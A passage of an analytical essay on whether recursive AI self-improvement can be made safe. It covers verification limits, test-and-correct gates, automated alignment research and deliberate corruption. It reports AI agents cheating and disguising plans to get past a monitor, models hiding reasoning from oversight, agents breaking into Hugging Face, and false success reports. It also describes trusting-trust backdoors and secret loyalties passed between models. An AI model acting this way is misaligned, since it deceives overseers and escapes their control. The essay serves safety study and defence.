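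Moser and colleagues rule out some apparent ways around the theorem. A gate that makes random choices also fails if it has to be right at least two times in three on every candidate. Keeping the gate secret may stop an attacker from finding the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, and the attacker can learn about the gate from its verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but the person wouldn't necessarily judge any better.

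### Choosing programs that come with proofs

The obvious reply is that engineers do not have to judge every possible program. They can write software in a form that is easy to prove safe and reject anything without a proof. Yampolskiy concedes in passing that programs people design with a specific goal in mind "avoid problems with Rice's theorem".

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, build on this reply. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that people can build a whole family of provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They want alignment to come from the architecture and every model to halt after finitely many steps. The hard part is finding operations that stay safe in combination. Reading a private file and sending a message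 may each be harmless, but a program that does one and then the other can leak the file.

Some widely used software already restricts the programs it runs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in each transaction, so every transaction has to stop.

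Restricting how an AI can change itself means losing some improvements. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that requires a proof for every change, like that of the Gödel machine, misses infinitely many improvements. The missed improvements need not be complex, since Pérez-Acle shows that any set of rules n bits long that never admits an unsafe program excludes some safe program of only about n bits. For safety, it is usually better to err toward rejection, because approving a bad successor could do far more harm than losing the progress a good one would bring.

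Another option is to check a program's behavior only up to a time limit. Running a program for T steps shows whether it misbehaves in those steps, although Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must take practically all T steps. This check misses anything that happens after the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which every step looks like progress but is really a loss. With ten tasks, for example, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. This happens without an attack, and the gate applies its own standard correctly every time. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

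Pérez-Acle also measured how often short tests fail, using 2.2 million randomly generated programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Seven checkers took shortcuts, such as running a program for half of its time limit or searching its text for the forbidden operation. Each was wrong about the program written against it at all eight time limits tried. The only checker that was always right ran the program for the full time.

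This suggests that the obstacle in Rice's theorem matters much more for sabotage than for accidents. The comparison is limited, though, because random strings of instructions are a poor model of code from a capable AI, and a self-improvement cycle selects variants that pass its tests. Accidental faults in such a cycle probably fall somewhere between random code and sabotage.

### When a system outgrows its evidence

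A self-improving system may also change how it learns, which raises a problem unrelated to Rice's theorem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* when such a system can still learn reliably from examples.

The answer depends on capacity, which measures how many different patterns a family of prediction rules can fit. For rules that sort examples into two classes, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

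Wang and colleagues use rules that label a number x between −1 and 1 as plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which changes sign at most once. Such rules can label two points in all four possible ways, but they cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, which gives a VC dimension of d + 1. With 100 examples, polynomials of degree 99 can match any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. A perfect match on those 100 examples is therefore no evidence that the rule will label the next one correctly.

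Now suppose the learner can raise the degree by one whenever that increases its own measure of success. Every polynomial of degree d is also available at degree d + 1, so the best fit to the existing examples never gets worse. If the measure also gives some credit for flexibility, every increase looks like an improvement, so the degree rises without limit.

The theorem covers any family of rules, not just polynomials. Let G contain every rule in every family that the system could reach by following its own policy for modifying itself. Learning keeps its general guarantee if and only if there is a finite number K such that

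VC(G) ≤ K

The guarantee is that for any margin ε and any risk δ, some number of examples is enough, whatever source they come from, to ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that

R(ĥ) ≤ R* + ε

Here ĥ is the rule the system learns, R(ĥ) is its error rate on new examples, and R* is the lowest error rate that rules in G can approach. If K is finite, the number of examples needed grows with K. If there is no such K, the system will fail on some source of data however many examples it collects.

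Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move between infinitely many such families may in effect be choosing from every possible rule.

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy called Two-Gate. A new version must do better on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must stay within a family whose capacity people capped before looking at those data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. This guarantee holds only while the gates stay in force. Wang and colleagues note that a system free to edit its gates may come under pressure to weaken them, so the gates also need protection,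 and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

The theorem supports the view that no plan can cover everything less strongly than it first appears to. It rules out a guarantee for unlimited growth, but it also identifies a plan that restores the guarantee. A system that loses a guarantee covering every source of data can still succeed on the data it actually encounters. Large neural networks, for example, can fit random labels, yet they usually learn well from real data. The theorem also assumes that examples arrive independently from a source that never changes, which poorly describes an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

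The theorem is about accuracy, not safety, but people's corrections are also data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that when a system's capacity far exceeds the amount of correction people can supply, it may learn each correction as a special case without changing its general behaviour. It would still look obedient in familiar tests. This argument is an analogy with the theorem and does not strictly follow from it, but it gives a reason to test whether a correction changes behaviour in cases that nobody corrected.

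### What the proof leaves unsaid

Even a flawless proof that a successor AI meets its specification does not establish that the specification captures what people want. For example, if a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return its output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

Self-improvement makes specifications harder to write because they must also define "better." Yampolskiy asks how to compare two versions of a system when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Almost no change improves a system in every respect, so its designers have to specify in advance which losses are acceptable.

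In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) raises the broadest version of this problem against guaranteed safe AI, a framework from Dalrymple and colleagues that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has an exact symbolic description of the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about whether the lander would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

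Advocates of formal proof had suggested machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

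Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can support a guarantee by showing that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, even if it never gives the actual temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in, without predicting the course of an illness. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

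I think this answers the demand for a simulated body, although Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond present abilities. But the statement may still differ from what people want. For example, a virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy crops.

Ammann's reply on specifications is more modest. Designers can list states that a system must never enter, which is easier than writing down everything people value. People can inspect the list and use AI tools to search it for gaps. Ammann adds that most other approaches to safety face the same problem, and that guaranteed safe AI is not a promise of "100% safety". The approach suits scientifically well-understood fields, such as managing an electrical grid, and Ammann would not use it to make chatbots safe.

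But Ammann also recommends the framework for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would write a cautious but true model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann's proposal contains a partial answer: require a proof that the AI's solution is correct and is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice of answer. This works for problems with a single right answer, but designing a better successor is unlikely to be one, because many different programs could qualify.

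Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with specifications and models, as opposed to proofs, before it was superhuman. AI has since made great progress with proofs, but the evidence on specifications is more mixed. One of Philipp's specifications, for example, had repeated faults.

### What is impossible and what is only hard

The theorems about computation all show that for every checker, there is some program it gets wrong, but not that every checker gets the same program wrong. No automatic procedure can always reach a verdict, approve every safe successor and reject every unsafe one for any system it is given. A guarantee for one carefully chosen system, relative to an exact specification and stated assumptions, is hard but not impossible to obtain.

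A fixed neural network with a fixed-size input finishes its calculation in a known number of steps, so Turing's halting problem doesn't arise, but checking the network can still be very hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. For one idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed can grow exponentially too. Both results describe worst cases, and engineers may be able to choose networks that are easier to check.

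Pérez-Acle gives a compact way to state what the designers of a gate need. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs that the gate must be able to accept, and A the programs that it does accept. The designers need a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

They cannot have one if O contains every safe program, but they may well succeed if O is a narrow class, such as programs assembled in a fixed way from approved parts. Safe self-improvement therefore depends on whether a class narrow enough to check can still contain successors worth building. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, a claim that no theorem proves or refutes.

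## The view that each step can be tested and corrected

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source project OpenCog, thought people would learn to make advanced AI safe mainly by building early versions and studying them. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he responded to people around the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), where he had held the title of director of research. They believed that anyone who built an AI with general intelligence without first having a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

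Goertzel had never seen the argument for this claim set out, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first was that few possible minds would care about people. The second was that human values are fragile, so an AI that got them slightly wrong could end up with no respect for them. The third was that once an AI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. The fourth was that this runaway would go badly unless it started from a provably safe design. Goertzel found only the first premise reasonably plausible. He accepted that a runaway was possible, but thought it very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be gradual, which would give people weaker systems to learn from first.

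His plan was to build artificial toddlers, household robots and scientists' assistants, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. People would then decide whether to go on, to pause, or to build an AI that guards against other dangerous technology. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave up on guaranteeing friendliness and looked for ways to make it more likely. One of their nine suggestions was to keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

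### The 2013 dispute over method

Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, added that a team that will use any technique that works should finish before a competitor that is waiting for a complete theory, so somebody has to develop safety measures for the messy systems that will arrive first. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving measures that were themselves 40% likely to work, or 16% overall, to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. They argued that the theorists would need such measures too, since a proof can contain a mistake and a real program always departs from the theory.

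Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% was the problem. He argued that somebody content with such a rough figure would never think in enough detail to notice that the risks of repeated self-modification add up to near-certain failure. He advised people to pick a smaller problem that they could solve and know they had solved.

A defender of the article answered that it had already conceded this point for runaway self-improvement. The open question was whether a runaway would soon follow the first general AI, or whether there would be a slower period in which imperfect safety measures could work while other people finished better ones. So far, progress looks closer to the slower course. AI systems have taken over much of the work of AI research one model generation at a time, and people have been able to examine each generation, though there is no guarantee that the pace will stay manageable.

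The commenters also disagreed about layered defences. One pointed out that a system has to beat every layer to escape, so even a weak layer adds some safety. Another expected a much more intelligent system to find a single flaw that defeated them all. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, because an alarm can show designers that their approach has failed while they can still abandon it. But he thought it suicidal to find a problem, correct it and declare the AI back on track, since the correction might remove whatever set off the alarm and leave the cause in place. This objection is central because AI companies now propose to correct problems and continue.

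### What the laboratories propose

Anthropic expects the steps between versions to need less and less human work. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a post in which the company writes that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it", without human involvement. Anthropic adds that it has not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. By September 2026, the company estimated that AI led about 26% of its research and development work, according to Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that help build their successors could also help with alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend.

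Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for pursuing self-improving AI in *An Alien Mind* (2026), but the essay also contains most of the case against hurrying. He strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI steers its research toward this because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and he thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. But he also writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

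Pachocki considers the ability to check whether alignment training has worked arguably more important at present than the training methods, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training in new situations. He doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Training that rewards good behaviour works well on average but can fail in situations it did not cover. For example, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned.

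He proposes directing automated research toward alignment and monitoring, and building a safety case for each more capable system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Development would slow whenever confidence in safety fell behind. He wants mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until those standards exist.

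eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, while it strengthened its safeguards. A company can therefore hold back an important training run, but OpenAI did so only after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal test.

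### A gate between versions

A gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one or helps to build the next. Some test whether the version has abilities that would make a failure dangerous. Others test how it behaves under pressure, or whether it has lost something its predecessor had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to AiNews, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and advises the company's leadership. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition can affect how strict the gate is.

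Small steps make each new version easier to test and correct. If two versions differ little, people have fewer changes to search when something goes wrong, and they lose little by restoring the older one. Because the older version is nearly as capable, it is also useful in helping people examine the newer one.

The arithmetic can be favourable too. The earlier figure of a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 modifications, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, assumed that nobody could undo a failure. Suppose instead that the gate catches 99% of faults and people restore the previous version each time. The chance that a modification introduces a fault and the gate misses it is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The chance that no fault gets through in 1,000 modifications is then

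0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Testers would also need far fewer than the 300,000 clean trials needed to confirm such a low rate directly. About 3,000 clean trials would support a fault rate below one in a thousand. If testers then planted 300 known faults, catching them all would support a miss rate below one in a hundred for the gate. This is probably the best quantitative argument for testing and correcting. It requires the planted faults to be as hard to notice as real ones, and the gate to remain as effective when the systems it checks become more capable.

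Restoring old weights does not recover data that a faulty version has leaked. If people discover a fault ten versions later, they also have to discard or re-examine everything those versions produced, possibly including the tests.

### Automated alignment research

If AI helps people build new models faster, safety research has to speed up too. The best evidence that AI can help with this comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models with about two to seven billion weights.

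Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent searched the literature, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. That program disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

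For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. The table gives the best result for each failure and the relative size of a larger model on which the fix also worked.

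| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% | 1.8× |
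| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
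| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, often 150 or more. But for all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also did better on almost every comparison under Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in adversarial conversations. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to build gates from several different tests.

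The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method won on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this comparison is weak because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

A further experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the 65% was measured with Petri, which Sonnet 5 was optimising for, so the result lacks the independent check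 that Petri provided for the smaller models' fixes.

Nobody tested whether any of these improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A self-improving system would keep training, so a fix that fades would have to be found and applied again. Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

### Errors that look like good research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine the plan that this work might lead to. They are at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the plan, people and copies of one agent gather evidence about the next agent and use it to estimate

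P(agent N + 1 is not scheming | evidence)

An agent is scheming if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, people deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research as the agents improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything.

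Their argument starts with research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is interpreting test results. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. They then have to judge how much these substitutes reveal about whether the AI would do serious harm.

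Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Treating the errors as independent could therefore produce a badly overconfident assessment, even from ten sound papers.

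People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce more work than people can check carefully. Later agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow. Bowkis and colleagues also cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

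Scientists usually recover from mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an ether carried light until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise, and their error did little harm in the meantime. But if developers are overconfident in their assessment of a powerful AI, they could put it into service before anyone discovers the error. Repeated testing is a much weaker safeguard if the first serious failure may leave no chance to correct it.

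One reply is to give AI only tasks where its mistakes would be easy to notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that their study is comparatively safe because benchmark scores, rather than a person's opinion, determine which fix wins. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks. After an earlier experiment of this kind, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Designing evaluations requires the sort of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

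Joe Carlsmith gives a more ambitious reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation itself, including on ways to detect scheming. Experimenters could check much of this work by building in the fault they want a method to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in research papers, and another would look for them with AI help. This would measure how often the gate misses errors in the kind of work where people know least about its miss rate. It would not settle whether a method that works on today's models will work on more capable ones.

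An accurate test can also measure the wrong thing. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification, but researchers from outside engineering were needed to study how pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

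In the experience of the research group Arcadia Impact, reading the agents' work closely doesn't solve this either. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the group describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often came away with mistaken impressions.

### Seeing the fault and trusting the tester

Testing and correcting works only if faults become visible before they do serious harm. OpenAI has mainly tried to detect faults by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards the result of the reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training does not directly teach the model to hide anything there. This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2013 objection, because it leaves one way of detecting faults out of the process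 that corrects the model.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can reason more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes to recover some of the lost ability to monitor models, partly by training monitors that read a network's internal activity, but expects that a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit progress.

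The August study depended on the same kind of visibility. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and one wrote in its reasoning that this was "just a lottery". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

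The tester must also be trustworthy. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so a weakness in the model could have affected all three. Using a different company's model as the monitor would help, though models with similar training data may still share faults. Giving a person the final decision helps only if that person can realistically refuse. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

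Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but thinks that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Once people stop taking part, their last alignment work is setting up the first automated researcher, so safety depends on whether that system shares their aims. One version then has to be right from the start, as the advocates of proof argued. Bowkis and colleagues likewise state that their plan requires the first agent not to be scheming. If somebody had deliberately corrupted that agent, it would be helping to write the safety case for its own successor.

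## The view that deliberate corruption is the harder problem

The arithmetic in favour of testing and correcting depended on the faults testers plant for practice being as hard to notice as the real ones. A saboteur will try to make the real fault harder to notice. On this view, careful planning can cope with honest mistakes but fails against an intelligent opponent who studies the plan.

Even very small programs can be hard to secure against an opponent. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses the protocols that computers on a network use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, but people routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, because an opponent can alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham liken designing these protocols to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong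 answers at the worst possible moment. Bruce Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which makes only random mistakes. Engineers have learned to withstand such mistakes in many critical systems. A system that keeps rewriting itself should be much harder to defend against an opponent than a protocol of five messages.

### Eight routes to a dangerous AI

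Yampolskiy argues in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) that malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, even though most work in the field concerned poor design. The paper classifies the ways an AI can become dangerous by their cause and by whether the danger enters before or after deployment.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access alters the software, or someone supplies unsafe training data | A hacker reverses the sign of the goal, so a system meant to cure cancer maximises the number of cases |
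| By mistake | Designers leave bugs, choose the wrong goal or build a system that resists correction | The system mishears a command, or obeys one that its user had not thought through |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that grows by improving itself acquires goals of its own | A superhuman system removes its safeguards, or behaves well for years until it can take over |

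Yampolskiy ranks the first row worst because a malicious designer can build in the faults from all the other rows. When the designer intends the harm, it doesn't help to reply, as sceptics about AI risk often do, that the feared behaviour is a side effect of particular designs, which better engineering might avoid. Yampolskiy expects that little could stop such people once AI is widespread, except perhaps a benevolent superintelligence that arrived first.

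The argument compares the worst cases of design error and deliberate corruption but leaves out how often each occurs. Every project has design errors, while people with the skill, access and desire to corrupt a leading AI may be rare. The two categories also overlap in a self-improving system. In the Hyperagents experiment, someone deliberately poisoned the benchmark, but the system itself then wrote the harmful instruction and passed it on.

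### Who builds the system, and for whom

Bill Hibbard thought the danger might come from an AI's owners. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) criticized the plan in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). Yudkowsky had written that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem.

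Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned those computers, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Yudkowsky's guidelines relied on terms such as "programmers' intentions" and "mistaken" without strictly defining them, so an owner could define them to suit itself. Goal preservation makes this worse, because an AI that reliably keeps its goals will also keep an owner's selfish goals.

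Hibbard wanted a strong public movement to force governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in May 2003, under the heading *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, so he did not need to know exactly how to regulate, though he later produced a draft. In another message, he proposed screening the people who teach young AIs in the same way as people who control major weapons. Yudkowsky considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

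In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that good intentions are "not only common, they're cheap". By default, he expected a disaster that starts with well-meaning researchers who have only shallow insight. Their AI makes haphazard improvements, its values drift, and then it becomes clever enough to preserve whatever values it has by that point. He thought safe builders would stand out by their ability to tell strong assurances from weak ones. He also thought they should have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than give it their own values.

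The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this would still be the builders' choice, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war. Someone else asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Both problems could arise even if everyone involved meant well, and greater technical skill would not solve them.

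Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against attackers who want an AI to serve them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that such an attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem. If nobody can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, the attacker will fail too, and may lose control of the AI along with everyone else. But this also means that better alignment methods help attackers as well as designers. Lack of competence may therefore be the main problem while those methods are poor, but malice may become the larger danger as they improve.

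Some attackers would not wait for good alignment methods. The same essay suggests that many might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. Someone who only wants to damage a rival's system does not need to align anything.

### A compiler that corrupts its successors

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the best-known design for corruption that reproduces itself in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture starts with the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so people need an old compiler to build a new one.

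Thompson builds the attack in three steps. The first is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source, a classic programming puzzle. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

The second step shows that a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. Suppose programmers want to add a symbol for the vertical tab character. They must first write in the compiler's source that the symbol stands for character number 11. After building and installing that version, they can replace the number in the source with the symbol, since the installed compiler already translates it correctly. The number 11 no longer appears in that part of the source, but every new compiler gets it from the previous one.

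In the third step, Thompson adds two rules to the compiler. The first applies when the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords at login, and makes that program also accept a password Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this rule, so the second rule inserts both rules whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself. After compiling this source once and installing the result, Thompson can delete both rules from the source.

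If S is the clean source and Bₙ is the compiler's binary code after n rebuilds, then

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ(S)

Reviewers read S, but the new binary also depends on the old one. If B₀ contains the hidden rules, so does every later version, however often people inspect S. This dependence has the same form as the equation for recursive self-improvement, with the compiler in place of the update procedure U. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He added that the attack would also work in other programs that handle code, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

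Thompson's compiler must recognise its own source. If programmers change that source enough, the second rule may stop working and the corruption may die out. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, built a version of the attack without this weakness. They attacked NixOS, a Linux operating system that people build from source with the help of about twenty ready-made programs. They tampered with one of these programs, strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs.

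During the build, the tampered strip altered the next copy of strip, which altered the one after it, although the source of every copy was clean. The tool worked only on finished programs, so changes to the source could not disrupt it. The final build environment no longer referred to the original ready-made programs, but its copy of strip was still corrupt. Malka and colleagues used this environment to build a complete graphical installer without any failures, and almost every program in the installer carried the hidden code. That code did nothing during the build, so it could not make any tests fail. Afterwards it only printed a message, but a real attacker could have made it steal passwords.

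### Loyalty that passes from model to model

A model that helps to train its successor is in much the same position as the old compiler. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has described how an attacker might exploit this by giving the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) distinguishes such loyalties by how often they operate and how much they leave to the model's judgement. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a fixed flaw into a program when a password appears, while one with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help that person or group in everything it does.

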